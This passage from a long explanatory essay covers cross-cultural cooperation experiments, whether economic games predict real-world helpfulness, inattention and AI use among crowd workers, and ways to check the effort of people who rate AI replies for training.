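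Worldwide, 69 percent of people took the smaller sum. The share was 83 percent in Western Europe, 62 percent in the Middle East and North Africa, and 56 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. It ranged from 28 percent in Egypt to over 90 percent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan, but exceeded half in 121 of the 125 countries. The study supports the claim that societies differ, but it also shows that willingness to cooperate with strangers is common far beyond the West.

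The study by Andre and colleagues also gives some support to the student comparisons. They looked separately at people aged 35 or under with at least a secondary education, who resemble students. Countries where these people cooperated more also tended to have higher contributions in the study by Herrmann and colleagues, though only 13 countries appeared in both studies.

Spadaro, Graf and colleagues (2022), however, found very little difference between societies. Their meta-analysis, *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, combined the results of 1,506 studies from 70 societies and adjusted for ten features of the experiments. Andre and colleagues reply that most of those studies used students and Western samples, and that the rules varied widely. If researchers in one country run mostly two-player games and those in another run mostly four-player games, the analysis has to estimate how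 much of the difference between the countries comes from the rules. Studies that used the same rules everywhere seem more reliable, and they do find differences between societies. Still, the meta-analysis is a reason not to treat a country's score in one game as a fixed national trait.

Egypt's ranking, for example, varied between studies. It came last in the climate game, with 28 percent cooperating. In the games run by Romano and colleagues, Egyptians gave 41 percent, almost exactly the average for the 42 countries. In *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies* (Jin, Romano and colleagues, 2025), 3,371 people played a public goods game in pairs. Egyptians contributed 67 percent, the second-highest average of the 13 societies, though the averages ranged only from 57 percent in Japan to 67 percent in Türkiye.

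The games probably explain part of this. In the climate game, someone who doesn't care about global warming, or doubts that the donation will help, has no reason to take less money. In Jin and colleagues' game, players earned a bonus if their joint contributions reached a threshold, so someone who expected their partner to contribute could earn more by contributing too. The samples also differed. Gallup reached people by telephone or at home, while the other two studies used online panels, whose Egyptian members may not be typical of Egyptians.

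### Differences within a country

A national average can also conceal large local differences. In *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City*, Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill (2011) ran dictator games with randomly selected residents of two neighbourhoods in Newcastle upon Tyne, England. Residents of the affluent neighbourhood gave away nearly half of the money, while residents of the deprived one gave about a tenth, a larger gap than the one between American adults and the Hadza. The researchers chose these neighbourhoods because they were at opposite ends of the scale of deprivation, so most areas of the city would probably differ less. But a study that recruited from only one of them could have put England near either end of an international ranking.

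In Romano and colleagues' data, favouritism towards compatriots also varied far more within countries than between them. The standard deviation was 1.25 among people in the same country and 0.13 among countries. The country someone lives in is therefore a very weak predictor of how strongly they favour compatriots.

### Raters in one country, users in another

Suppose a company hires raters in Kenya to judge answers that Americans will read. In games run by Romano and colleagues, Kenyans gave 39 percent and Americans gave 48 percent. The games measured generosity to strangers, while the inheritance example concerns duties to family, so Kenyan raters may not be less likely to favour a share for the brother who gave up work to nurse the mother. Andre and colleagues found less cooperation with strangers in countries with historically tight kinship. If people in those countries also feel stronger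 obligations to relatives, their raters could favour the brother more often than Americans do.

The raters may also differ from most people in their own country. A company that needs people to judge long English texts on a computer will hire those who read English well and have a reliable internet connection. Two groups can differ widely even within one city, as in Newcastle. Online panels are probably a better guide than nationally representative samples to how such raters would behave in a game, but neither replaces testing the raters themselves.

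The company should also be cautious about how it encourages careful work. If it lets raters penalize one another for poor labels, the scheme will resemble the punishment game, and a trial in Boston won't show whether it would work in Muscat or Athens. Penalties that the company imposes itself are different, because raters can't use them to take revenge on careful colleagues.

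## Whether behaviour in games predicts behaviour in other settings

A company that had its raters play these games would learn how they divide money while a researcher records their choices, but not whether the generous players are also generous elsewhere. Levitt and List's 2007 article made this question a central dispute in experimental economics, and several research teams have since compared how the same people behave in games and in everyday situations.

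### How the laboratory could change behaviour

Levitt and List assume that people care about money and also about doing what they think is right. In their model, the value of an action to a person is the sum of two parts:

value = moral payoff (action, stakes, norms, scrutiny) + wealth (action, stakes)

Suppose a player can give a stranger $5 out of $10. Keeping everything would make the player uncomfortable, and the player would pay up to $3 to avoid that discomfort when alone and up to $6 when watched. The player will therefore keep the $5 when alone and give it when watched, even though the player's values are the same in both cases.

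Scrutiny should therefore raise measured cooperation. In one of List's experiments, sports-card dealers in a laboratory supplied better cards to buyers who offered more money. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. There, higher offers brought better cards only when the dealer had a reputation to protect. Evidence from dictator games is more mixed. When one team prevented the experimenter from knowing who had given what, the share of players giving at least $3 out of $10 fell from 46 to 16 percent. But Snowberg and Yariv found little observer effect at Caltech, and they note that a later dictator experiment found none.

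Context can push cooperation in either direction. Players defect in the prisoner's dilemma at sharply different rates depending on whether the experimenter calls it the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. Players also bring habits from ordinary life, where they usually deal with the same people again. Someone who cooperates out of a habit of protecting their reputation will look generous in a one-shot game.

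Low stakes should raise measured cooperation, because cooperating costs participants little. In one dictator experiment, the median offer fell from 40 to 20 percent when the sum rose from $10 to $100. Another experiment found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40, so stakes may matter little within the range researchers normally use.

The studies of student volunteers in Melbourne and Zurich gave little support to the idea that experiments attract people who are eager to please, which would raise cooperation. Levitt and List also point out that people choose their occupations. Financial trading may attract people who care less about others than students do, and the clergy may attract people who care more, so the direction of the bias depends on the setting outside the laboratory.

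Restricted choices should also raise cooperation. In the dictator game, a player can only give or keep money, so keeping everything is the least generous choice available. When experimenters also allowed players to take up to $10 from the other person, players gave little. In another experiment, most of the people who shared would rather have avoided the game, and some paid to do so. Laboratory sessions are also short. In a field experiment on gift exchange, workers who received extra pay as a gift worked harder than other workers for the first few hours, but not after that.

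Laboratory games can also understate cooperation. Most involve anonymous strangers who can't talk to each other, but people are usually kinder to relatives and friends, or when their own children are watching.

Most of these arguments are about how much people cooperate on average. If being watched raised everyone's giving by $2, the most generous people in the laboratory would still be the most generous outside it. Games would predict individual behaviour poorly only if people differed in how they reacted to the laboratory, or if generosity in one situation was only weakly related to generosity in another.

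### Replies from experimental economists

One reply to the critics is that laboratory experiments are the best way to study the factors that worry them. In a 2009 article in *Science*, Falk and Heckman argued that most of the objections raise questions that researchers can examine in the laboratory, "suggesting the wisdom of conducting more lab experiments, not fewer". A researcher can raise the stakes or remove the observer while holding everything else fixed, which is rarely possible outside the laboratory.

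In his 2011 reply, *The promise and success of lab-field generalizability in experimental economics*, Camerer also questioned how much resemblance to the outside world matters. He wrote that most experimental economists agree that realism and generalizability are "not especially important". For example, an experiment that tests whether people always maximize their own earnings doesn't need to resemble any particular market. Levitt and List accept that generalizability may not matter in a first test of a theory. But Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, doubt that many experimenters would be content to study only how people play games. A company that wants to predict how its raters will behave needs to know more than how people play games.

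Defenders of laboratory experiments can also cite cases where laboratory and field results agree. Snowberg and Yariv give examples from research on tax compliance, corruption and the effect of co-workers on productivity. In *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges*, Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues (2017) tested one treatment both in games and on real donations. Just before a game, they asked some MTurk workers what was morally right. These workers gave an average of 31 percent in the dictator game, compared with 21 percent among the others, and 48 percent in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 33 percent. A similar prompt in a crowdfunding campaign with 1,800 people raised donations to humanitarian organisations by about 44 percent.

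These comparisons show that a treatment can shift behaviour in the same direction in both settings, but not that the people who give most in a game also give most to charity, which is closer to what is needed to answer the values question.

### Tests on the same people

In *Do People Behave in Experiments as in the Field?*, Benz and Meier (2008) also used the University of Zurich's two student funds. They gave 99 students 12 francs each in class and let them donate any part of it to the same funds. Another 83 students received 18 francs each and could donate to two charities unrelated to the university. The students didn't know that the researchers would compare these choices with their earlier and later donations.

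In the first group, classroom giving correlated at 0.28 with donations over the previous four semesters and at 0.40 with donations over the next four. In the second group, the figures were 0.26 and 0.25. Students who had never donated to the funds still gave 8 of their 12 francs in class, and those who had always donated gave 10.5. The classroom therefore seems to have made the least generous students look much more like the others, although only about a dozen students had never donated and the classroom money was a gift from the researchers. Benz and Meier consider the correlations fairly strong by the standards of psychology, where few studies have found correlations above 0.3 between behaviour in two different situations.

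Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez used more games and more situations. They recruited 363 people at the London School of Economics for three sessions in one week. In the second session, participants played dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. As they left the third session, each met a research assistant who needed help carrying boxes, asked to borrow a phone, or was collecting money for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself. Participants had just received £30 in notes and coins, so they had money to give.

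Most people helped with the boxes (88 percent) or lent their phone (70 percent), and between a third and just over half gave to each of the collections. Their decisions in the games barely predicted who helped. Of 48 correlations between game decisions and behaviour outside, only one was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab* counts 40 correlations, apparently because it leaves out a measure that combined the three collections, and reports that none was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

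The individual tests were weak because each situation involved only 44 to 73 people. If the true correlation were 0.2, a sample of 50 would detect it less than a third of the time. But the three collections together involved 180 people, and dictator giving didn't significantly predict their donations either. A sample of that size would detect a correlation of 0.25, like the weakest one in Zurich, about nine times in ten.

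Other studies fall between these two. In Peru, borrowers who were more trustworthy in a trust game were more likely to repay their loans a year later, but their contributions in a public goods game didn't predict repayment. The published version of the London study (2019) includes a systematic review of earlier research. According to *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023), the review found that 39.7 percent of reported correlations were significant and that the average correlation was 0.14. The true average may be lower, since researchers are more likely to publish a correlation than the lack of one.

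It is also unclear which behaviours each game should predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals and found that 34 connected their games to settings outside the laboratory, ranging from charity and labour relations to tipping and military action. Without an agreed list of behaviours, a researcher can dismiss a missing correlation by saying that the game was never meant to predict that behaviour, or explain a positive one with an analogy invented afterwards.

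Games predict behaviour much better when they resemble the situation where that behaviour occurs. Wang and Navarro-Martinez had students in Barcelona play one of several versions of the dictator game. A few days later, each student walked past a woman collecting for a charity on campus. In the standard game, giving to another student had a correlation of 0.21 with the later donation. Replacing the other student with a charity made no real difference. When students also had to earn the money by typing strings of characters, the correlation rose to 0.58, and when they handed their donation to a collector in person, it rose to 0.65. About 100 students took part in each experiment. The changes didn't help predict which students would later look at information about volunteering, so the new versions seem to have measured how people respond to charity collectors rather than how helpful they are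 in general.

### How much noise can explain

Measurement error lowers all of these correlations. For example, someone who refuses to help with boxes may be late for a train, and someone who gives $5 in a game may have chosen the middle of the scale without much thought.

The formula for noise given earlier gives a rough estimate of how much this matters in the Barcelona results. Even if the last version of the game had no noise, its correlation of 0.65 with campus donations would be possible only if noise made up at most 58 percent of the variation in donations, because √(1 − 0.58) is about 0.65. If the standard game was as noisy as dictator giving on MTurk (18 percent), its true correlation with donations was at most 0.21/√(0.82 × 0.42), or about 0.36. Noise may therefore explain a good part of the weak prediction, but even without noise the standard game would predict donations much less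 well than the version with earned money and a collector.

Noise explains less in Zurich. Donations in different semesters correlate at about 0.8, so an average over four semesters contains little noise. If the classroom decision was as noisy as dictator giving at Caltech, removing all noise would raise the correlations from 0.25–0.40 to 0.28–0.45.

Noise matters more when the aim is to predict how helpful people are in general. A single act then becomes a poor measure even if the person would repeat it every time, since somebody may always refuse to lend a phone and always help with boxes. Averaging many different acts reduces this problem. If any two acts have a correlation of r, the share of the variation in an average of k acts that reflects a general tendency is:

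k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose r is 0.1, the game contains 18 percent noise, and the true correlation between the game and general helpfulness is 0.5. The share is 0.10 for one act and 0.85 for an average of 50. The game would then correlate at 0.5 × √(0.82 × 0.10) = 0.14 with a single act, the same as the average in the review, and at 0.42 with the average of 50 acts. This doesn't prove that the true correlation is 0.5, because a weaker true correlation and less noise could also produce 0.14.

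In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) tracked people's helpful acts for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. Behaviour in the games correlated weakly with single acts, but the games predicted behaviour much better as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds. Participants reported their own acts, so part of the link could come from people who like to appear generous both in games and in reports.

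This is encouraging for research on raters, because one rater may produce hundreds of labels. A researcher could compare a rater's choices in games with how often they prefer the more generous of two replies. The researcher would also need a good measure of attention. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) warn in *Experimenting with measurement error* that noise makes statistical controls imperfect, so adjusting for a noisy attention score would remove only part of the effect of careless work.

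### Games and rating tasks

Rating AI answers differs from a one-shot game on most of the points Levitt and List raised. The table shows a typical arrangement for each point, though companies' practices vary.

| | One-shot game | Rating task |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches | A researcher, who can usually see each choice | The company, which records every label and may check some of them |
| What is at stake for the person choosing | Part of a sum of money | Usually nothing that depends on which answer is chosen, but time and perhaps future work |
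| Who bears the consequences | A partner, who gains or loses a known amount | Users of the trained model, by an unknown and probably tiny amount per label |
| How far guidelines replace personal judgment | Hardly at all, since the rules explain the payoffs but not what to choose | From very little to almost entirely, depending on the company |
| How often the task repeats | Once | Often hundreds of times |

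Scrutiny probably affects raters differently from players. A player who feels watched may give more to look kind, while a rater who expects to be checked has a reason to choose the reply the company would choose. If the guidelines favour replies that answer the user's question without moral advice, closer checking could make raters less likely to pick the reply that proposes a share for the brother.

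The difference in cost matters most for the values question. A player who gives away $5 in a dictator game has $5 less, but a rater normally earns the same amount whichever reply they choose. In Levitt and List's model, the wealth part of utility is then equal for both choices, so the decision can depend only on the moral part, the guidelines and the quality of the writing. A game, by contrast, measures how much money a person will give up to do what they think is right.

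Two raters might both believe that the brother deserves a share. One has savings and gives away half the money in a dictator game, while the other is behind on rent and keeps all of it. They would probably choose the same reply despite their different choices in the game.

A pool of raters who give little in games may therefore still favour generous replies. Capraro and colleagues' results also support this, because people gave more after merely being asked what was right, which suggests that their usual choices didn't fully reflect their moral views. Raters make a similar judgment when they label replies, but they don't have to give up money to act on it. Their values could even influence labels more than choices in games, provided that the guidelines let raters apply them.

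For the same reason, raters' values could affect their labels even if a study found no link between game choices and labels. The game might be a poor measure of those values. A better test would also ask raters what share they think the brother should get, and check whether their answers predict their choices between replies.

The question of effort is closer to the games, because a careful rater gives up time. But a game lasts a few minutes, while rating may continue for weeks. Some workers' extra effort faded after a few hours, so a rater who returns money in a trust game, or works hard on the first day after a pay rise, may not still be reading carefully a month later.

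## Attention and random answering in crowd samples

A choice in a game is evidence of a person's values only if the person has read the rules. People in a laboratory have little else to do, but crowd workers play on their own computers, often for small sums and with other paid tasks waiting, so some may click without reading.

### Early comparisons of online and laboratory games

Early studies suggested that inattention was not a serious problem. Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The online laboratory*, had 30 people at Harvard and 155 MTurk workers play the same one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with stakes a tenth as large on MTurk. The cooperation rate was 37 percent at Harvard and 47 percent on MTurk, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 74 MTurk workers who correctly answered all five questions about the payoffs, 39 percent cooperated, almost the same rate as at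 Harvard.

This match is weaker evidence than it appears because the laboratory sample had only 30 people, so the margin of error on its figure runs from about 20 to 54 percent. The numbers also imply that the 81 workers who got a question wrong cooperated about 54 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from random choice.

Horton and colleagues also repeated a famous experiment on wording, in which people choose between a safe and a risky programme against a disease. In the original, 72 percent chose the safe programme when the text described lives saved, and 22 percent when it described deaths. On MTurk the figures were 69 and 41 percent, so the effect went in the same direction but shrank from 50 points to 28. Random answering would shrink the effect, but other differences between the samples could too.

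A longer game gives people more time to lose interest. *Conducting interactive experiments online* (Arechar, Gächter and Molleman, 2017) compared how 248 MTurk workers and 72 laboratory participants at Harvard and Yale played Herrmann and colleagues' public goods game, with and without punishment.

| | Laboratory | MTurk |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution without punishment, out of 20 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
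| First round without punishment | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| Last round without punishment | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Average contribution with punishment | 16.3 | 17.2 |
| Opportunities to punish that players used | 17% | 7% |

The workers contributed more than the laboratory participants, as non-students usually do, but contributions fell at a similar rate in both samples and rose once players could punish each other. Workers also responded about as strongly as laboratory participants to what their group had contributed in the previous round, which people clicking at random would not do.

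But the procedure had already filtered out many inattentive workers. About 17 percent of those who reached the comprehension questions never solved them, and others left before that point. Of those who started playing, 18 percent dropped out. The software removed anyone who stopped responding, and they weren't paid. Only 53 percent of groups finished with all four members, and the results come from those groups. Arechar and colleagues found that dropouts had contributed and punished about as much as the rest of their group, so losing them probably didn't distort the level of cooperation. Still, the results are based on workers who kept responding through a session that took 28 minutes on average.

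### Games with an obviously better choice

Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021), in *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, measured inattention more directly. They spent about $1,650 on each of three pools, which paid for 74 students in a laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh, 548 MTurk workers and 385 Prolific workers. Participants had to answer questions about the rules correctly before playing. They then chose between two options in each of four games. The table shows what a player earns in each case.

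| Game | Both cooperate | Player cooperates, partner defects | Player defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher dilemma | $21 | $2 | $28 | $8 |
| Milder dilemma | $19 | $8 | $22 | $9 |
| First easy game | $17 | $12 | $16 | $10 |
| Second easy game | $15 | $16 | $10 | $11 |

The first two games are prisoner's dilemmas. The other two are easy because cooperating earns the player more whatever the partner does. In the first easy game, defecting costs the player $1 or $2 and the partner $5 or $6. In the second, defecting costs the player $5 and gives the partner only $1. Defecting therefore makes no sense for a selfish player or for one who wants the pair to earn as much as possible.

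Yet 11 percent of the students, 37 percent of the MTurk workers and 12 percent of the Prolific workers defected in at least one easy game. Some may have done so on purpose. In the first easy game, a player who defects against a cooperator ends with $16 to the partner's $12, which might appeal to someone who cares mainly about winning.

Competitiveness can't explain why the order of the options mattered on MTurk. About a third of the participants in each pool saw the options in reverse. On MTurk, about 32 percent defected in an easy game when cooperation came first, compared with 48 percent when defection came first. In the laboratory and on Prolific, the order had no statistically significant effect.

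### How many people answered at random

These shares understate inattention, because a person who tosses a coin in both easy games has a one-in-four chance of cooperating in both. Gupta and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture model, which treats a pool as a blend of several types of people and estimates the size of each type from the pattern of choices. They assumed three types. Attentive players always cooperate in the easy games, random players choose each option half the time, and a third type always takes whichever option comes first. The model predicts that the share who defect at least once will be:

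- ¾ × random share, when cooperation comes first
- ¾ × random share + first-option share, when defection comes first

In the laboratory, 10.8 percent of participants defected at least once and the order made little difference, so the random share is 10.8/0.75 = 14.4 percent. For each pool, the researchers looked for the shares that made the observed choices most likely. They re-estimated the shares for a 2023 revision of the paper, by Rigotti, Wilson and Gupta.

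| | Laboratory | MTurk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answering, 2021 estimate | 14% | 51% | 18% |
| Always the first option, 2021 estimate | 0% | 8% | 1.5% |
| Random answering, 2023 estimate | 14% | 45% | 15% |
| Always the first option, 2023 estimate | 0% | 11% | 2% |

The 2023 estimates fit the data better, implying that 37 percent of MTurk workers would defect in an easy game, which was the observed rate. The 2021 estimates imply 41 percent. On either estimate, more than half of the workers ignored the payoffs, although all had just passed a test on how to read them.

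Inattention on this scale makes real effects hard to detect. If 55 percent of a pool ignores the payoffs, a 10-point effect among attentive people shrinks to 4.5 points in the whole pool, and a researcher needs about five times as many people to detect it (1/0.45² ≈ 5). MTurk can still be good value, because each participant there cost about $3, compared with $4.36 on Prolific and $22 in the laboratory. Gupta and colleagues calculated that a reliable test of the difference between the two dilemmas would cost about $660 on Prolific, $1,830 on MTurk and $2,940 in the laboratory. These estimates hold only if attentive online workers react to the payoffs as strongly as students do.

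### Weaker reactions to temptation

The two dilemmas were a test of that assumption. Their severity can be compared with the Rapoport ratio, which uses the four payoffs defined earlier:

ρ = (R − P)/(T − S)

The ratio is higher when joint cooperation gains a lot and defecting alone gains little. It is (21 − 8)/(28 − 2) = 0.50 in the harsher dilemma and (19 − 9)/(22 − 8) = 0.71 in the milder one. From earlier laboratory data, Gupta and colleagues estimated that:

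share who cooperate = 1/(1 + 5.66 × exp(−3.32ρ))

This gives 48 percent in the harsher dilemma and 65 percent in the milder one, a rise of 17 points. (The 2021 version of the paper put the predicted rise at 14 points, and the revision corrected it.)

On Prolific, cooperation was 57 percent in the harsher dilemma and 58 percent in the milder one. Inattention explains little of the shortfall, because even with 18 percent of workers not paying attention, a 17-point rise should still have shown up as 14 points. On MTurk, cooperation was slightly lower in the milder dilemma. When revising the paper, the researchers added 74 Pittsburgh students who played over Zoom and 541 MTurk workers from a list vetted by the research company CloudResearch. Cooperation was 12 points higher in the milder dilemma in both student samples and 7 points higher among the vetted workers.

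Gupta and colleagues then gave another 125 Prolific workers two further dilemmas with much stronger temptation. Cooperation fell from 58 percent in the mildest game to 32 percent in the harshest (ρ = 0.05). This 26-point fall was well short of the 48 points the formula predicts, or about 40 after allowing for inattention. Cooperation fell by the same amount among a further 165 vetted MTurk workers. No students played the extra games, so the comparison depends on the formula being right for such extreme payoffs.

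The flat result on Prolific may be partly due to chance. In the second Prolific sample, cooperation in the original two dilemmas rose 9 points, from 49 to 58 percent, close to the students' 12-point rise. Chance could account for the change, or the harsher games may have made people notice the temptation. The student figure, based on 74 people, is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The weaker reaction in the extreme games seems more reliable because it appeared in two online samples.

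Online workers may have different preferences. Among people who cooperated in both easy games, 32 percent of the laboratory students also cooperated in both dilemmas, compared with 47 percent on Prolific and 51 percent of the vetted workers. Someone who cooperates in both dilemmas does not react to the difference between them. This fits the earlier comparisons, in which Minnesota students included fewer unconditional cooperators than townspeople did, and Caltech students reacted most when the experimenters doubled or halved their gifts.

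The stakes also differed. Every student received the payoff from one of the four games, but only one in ten online pairs did. Defecting against a cooperating partner in the harsher dilemma earns an extra $7, worth $1.75 on average to a student and 17.5 cents to an online worker. Workers who barely care about 17.5 cents have little reason to react when the temptation to defect changes. Snowberg and Yariv found that halving the pay on MTurk hardly changed average choices, but a tenfold difference could matter more. The students who played over Zoom also received student pay, so their results make it unlikely that playing online is itself the cause but don't rule out the difference in stakes.

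A third possible explanation is experience with experiments. In a 2010 version of *The Online Laboratory*, Horton and colleagues expected online workers to know much less about experiments than laboratory students. But Arechar and colleagues cite 2014 research that found the median MTurk worker had taken part in 300 academic studies, 20 of them in the previous week. People who have played many games might settle into a habit, such as always cooperating, and stop looking closely at the payoffs. Yet practice seems to have made Caltech students less generous, so it isn't clear why it would make online workers more cooperative.

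Preferences are the best-supported explanation, because students also differed from other adults in studies where everyone faced the same stakes. Separating the effect of preferences from that of stakes would require paying online workers as much as laboratory participants.

Crowd workers may react weakly to payoffs in a game and still care about pay. Horton and colleagues offered MTurk workers a second typing task at different prices, and acceptance rose from 48 percent at 1 cent to 92 percent at 25 cents. They also cite a study by Mason and Watts in which lower pay reduced the amount of work people did but not its quality. If that holds for raters, a company that pays more per comparison could get more labels but not better ones.

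### The decline of MTurk and the arrival of AI

MTurk data seems to have become much worse since the early studies. In Snowberg and Yariv's data from 2016, dictator giving was hardly noisier among MTurk workers than among Caltech students. Their measure of noise isn't directly comparable to the share of people who answer at random, but such a small gap seems very unlikely if half the workers were ignoring the payoffs. Rigotti and colleagues cite research that dates the decline to shortly before the pandemic, and a 2021 comparison that found MTurk workers far less attentive than workers on more selective platforms. The finding that MTurk workers fall between students and the public in generosity therefore applies to MTurk in 2016 and may not hold today.

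Workers can now also avoid the task by using AI language models. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave a short survey about drones and privacy to 250 American participants on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025. They recorded typing, copying and pasting. They suspected AI use if a participant copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted text at least once per open question, or admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected 4 of 50 Prolific workers (8 percent) and 41 of 49 MTurk workers (84 percent) of using AI.

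Nobody knows how many of these answers AI wrote. Someone might paste in answers they drafted in another program, and someone clicking at random might report using AI when they hadn't. Some of the MTurk accounts may not have belonged to separate people, since 41 percent came from closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Still, these errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 76 points. In most earlier studies, between a fifth and just under half of participants were suspected of using AI or recorded doing so, though tasks and methods varied. One estimated that 33 to 46 percent of MTurk workers used AI to summarize a text.

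The answers suspected of being written with AI were longer than the others and more alike. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with 1 of the other 153 participants. Of the suspected users, 67 percent correctly answered a multiple-choice comprehension question that current AI models answer easily, compared with 91 percent of the others. Xu and Malkin think some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves. But 41 of the 46 were on MTurk and nearly all the others were on Prolific, so these differences may come from the platforms more than from AI use.

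AI answers pull a group's average towards whatever the model tends to choose, whereas random answers pull it towards 50 percent. AI answers may also be harder to detect, because a current model would probably choose correctly in both easy games, making the worker who used it look attentive. Xu and Malkin found no participants using AI agents that can fill in a whole survey by themselves, but they collected their data before such agents were widely available, so the 8 percent on Prolific is a poor guide to the situation now. A similar problem arises when raters use AI to judge AI answers.

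### What screening achieves and whom it removes

Some common safeguards do little. Many researchers admit only workers with very high approval rates on past tasks. Xu and Malkin required a rate above 98 percent and still suspected most of the MTurk workers. This may be partly because researchers often pay everyone, as Xu and Malkin did, so careless workers keep their high ratings. Checking for unusually fast answers wouldn't have helped either, because the suspected AI users took longer than other people.

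In the MTurk version of the survey that blocked copy and paste, 29 percent of participants gave useless replies, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about privacy policy. Another 14 percent sent no typing data, perhaps because they had disabled the code that recorded it. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin simply asked 50 people not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it, but the basic version had only 4 suspected cases, so the difference could be chance.

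Choosing workers by their record on attention tests seems to work better. CloudResearch selects workers for its approved list partly this way, and Rigotti and colleagues estimate that 84 percent of those they recruited from it were attentive, about the same as in the laboratory. Workers on the list also appear to be more attentive within an ordinary MTurk sample. Of the original 548 MTurk workers, 162 were on the list, and an estimated 81 percent of these were attentive, compared with 45 percent of the whole sample.

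These figures imply that about 131 attentive workers were on the list and 113 were not. Using only workers on the list would have removed nine tenths of the inattentive workers, but also almost half of the attentive ones. Losing them matters little if they think like the attentive workers on the list. CloudResearch states that its list matches the demographics of MTurk as a whole, but it doesn't disclose exactly how it chooses workers. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Thomas and Clifford, which suggests that strict exclusion can reduce noise without biasing the sample.

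The effect of screening with comprehension questions is harder to judge. When Horton and colleagues excluded everyone who had answered one wrong, measured cooperation fell from 47 to 39 percent. If the excluded workers had been clicking at random, the lower figure is closer to the truth. But some of them may have been cooperative people who struggled with a table of payoffs, in which case the screening made the pool look more selfish than it was. The cooperation rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

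A company that screens raters faces the same problem. Someone who can't work out the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma may still judge well which reply treats the brother fairly. If a test excludes people with less schooling and they see family duties differently, the remaining labels will be more consistent but less representative of the public. A question about the two replies would be a safer test than a puzzle because it checks whether the rater has read them and requires no unrelated skills.

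## Careless, unstable and machine-assisted preference labels

A screening test can show that a rater is able to compare two replies carefully, but not that they will keep doing so for the next 500 pairs. Careful reading takes time that the rater could spend on other paid work, and the company gets most of the benefit. Rating resembles the public goods game in this respect, but the rater's incentive may be even weaker, because players in the game get part of their contribution back, while one careful label has no noticeable effect on the trained model.

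### Checking effort when there is no right answer

To pay only for careful work, a company must be able to recognize it. The company can check photograph labels against correct answers, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that comparisons of AI answers usually have no correct label, because two careful people may prefer different replies. The quality of the finished model is also a poor guide to whether a particular rater was careful, since it depends on many raters and becomes known only later. Liu and colleagues cite research that found noise rates above 20 percent in many preference datasets, though carelessness is only one possible cause.

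They describe effort with a simple model. A rater reads a share η of the pairs and chooses as a careful person would, then tosses a coin for the rest. If a share p of careful people prefer reply A, the rater chooses A with probability:

η × p + (1 − η) × ½

If 73 percent of careful people prefer A, a rater who reads every pair has a 73 percent chance of choosing it, and one who reads half of the pairs and guesses at random on the rest has a 61.5 percent chance.

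Companies usually check raters by having an expert label some of the same pairs. Suppose the expert and a careful rater each have a 73 percent chance of preferring A. They would agree 61 percent of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), while a rater who never reads would agree with the expert 50 percent of the time. Telling the two raters apart reliably would take well over 100 checked pairs.

Liu and colleagues therefore propose checking whether raters are consistent with themselves. In the simplest version, the company shows raters the same pairs again later. A careful rater with settled opinions makes the same choices again, even if few people share those opinions. Someone who clicks at random has a 3 percent chance of repeating their earlier choices on all five of five pairs.

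Agreement among raters is another common check, and researchers have designed payment schemes that reward it. Such schemes can pay raters more for answering dishonestly. In the example above, a rater who prefers B would match another careful rater 27 percent of the time by saying so, and 73 percent of the time by choosing A. Raters could also agree perfectly without reading the replies if they all picked the longer one.

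### Hidden test questions and bonuses

Companies can also mix in "golden questions", whose answers they already know. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that a good golden question has a nearly certain answer and looks like an ordinary task. If raters can recognize the test, they can read that question and click through the rest. An instruction such as "choose B to show that you are reading" has a certain answer but is easy to recognize. In experiments with preference data on Prolific, golden questions revealed raters' behaviour better than such instructions. This result is about detecting careless work, so it doesn't show how much a bonus would improve labels.

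*How Humans Help LLMs* mathematically compares two ways to reward raters, a fixed bonus for passing a threshold and pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Under either scheme, the company does worse than if it could observe effort directly, but the shortfall shrinks as it checks more pairs. With n checks, the shortfall is proportional to 1/√(n log n) for the fixed bonus and to 1/n for rising pay. Going from 100 to 400 checks would reduce it to about 44 percent of its earlier size with the fixed bonus and to 25 percent with rising pay. The shortfall probably shrinks more slowly with the fixed bonus because raters who are sure to pass the threshold gain nothing from taking more care.

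Mason and Watts's study and the field experiment on gift exchange give little reason to expect higher pay alone to produce better labels. Raising the pay per comparison from 20 to 40 cents also doubles what a rater can earn by clicking without reading. Higher pay should improve labels mainly if careless raters risk losing the work.

### Raters who have no settled opinion

Checking raters' answers against their own earlier ones works only if careful raters have settled opinions. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue that careful raters often have no settled opinions. That research includes a 1964 study by Converse in which people often contradicted themselves when asked the same political questions months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answer, illustrated here with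 scores that individual raters gave to the same AI reply on different occasions.

| Kind of answer | Example | Main test |
|---|---|---|
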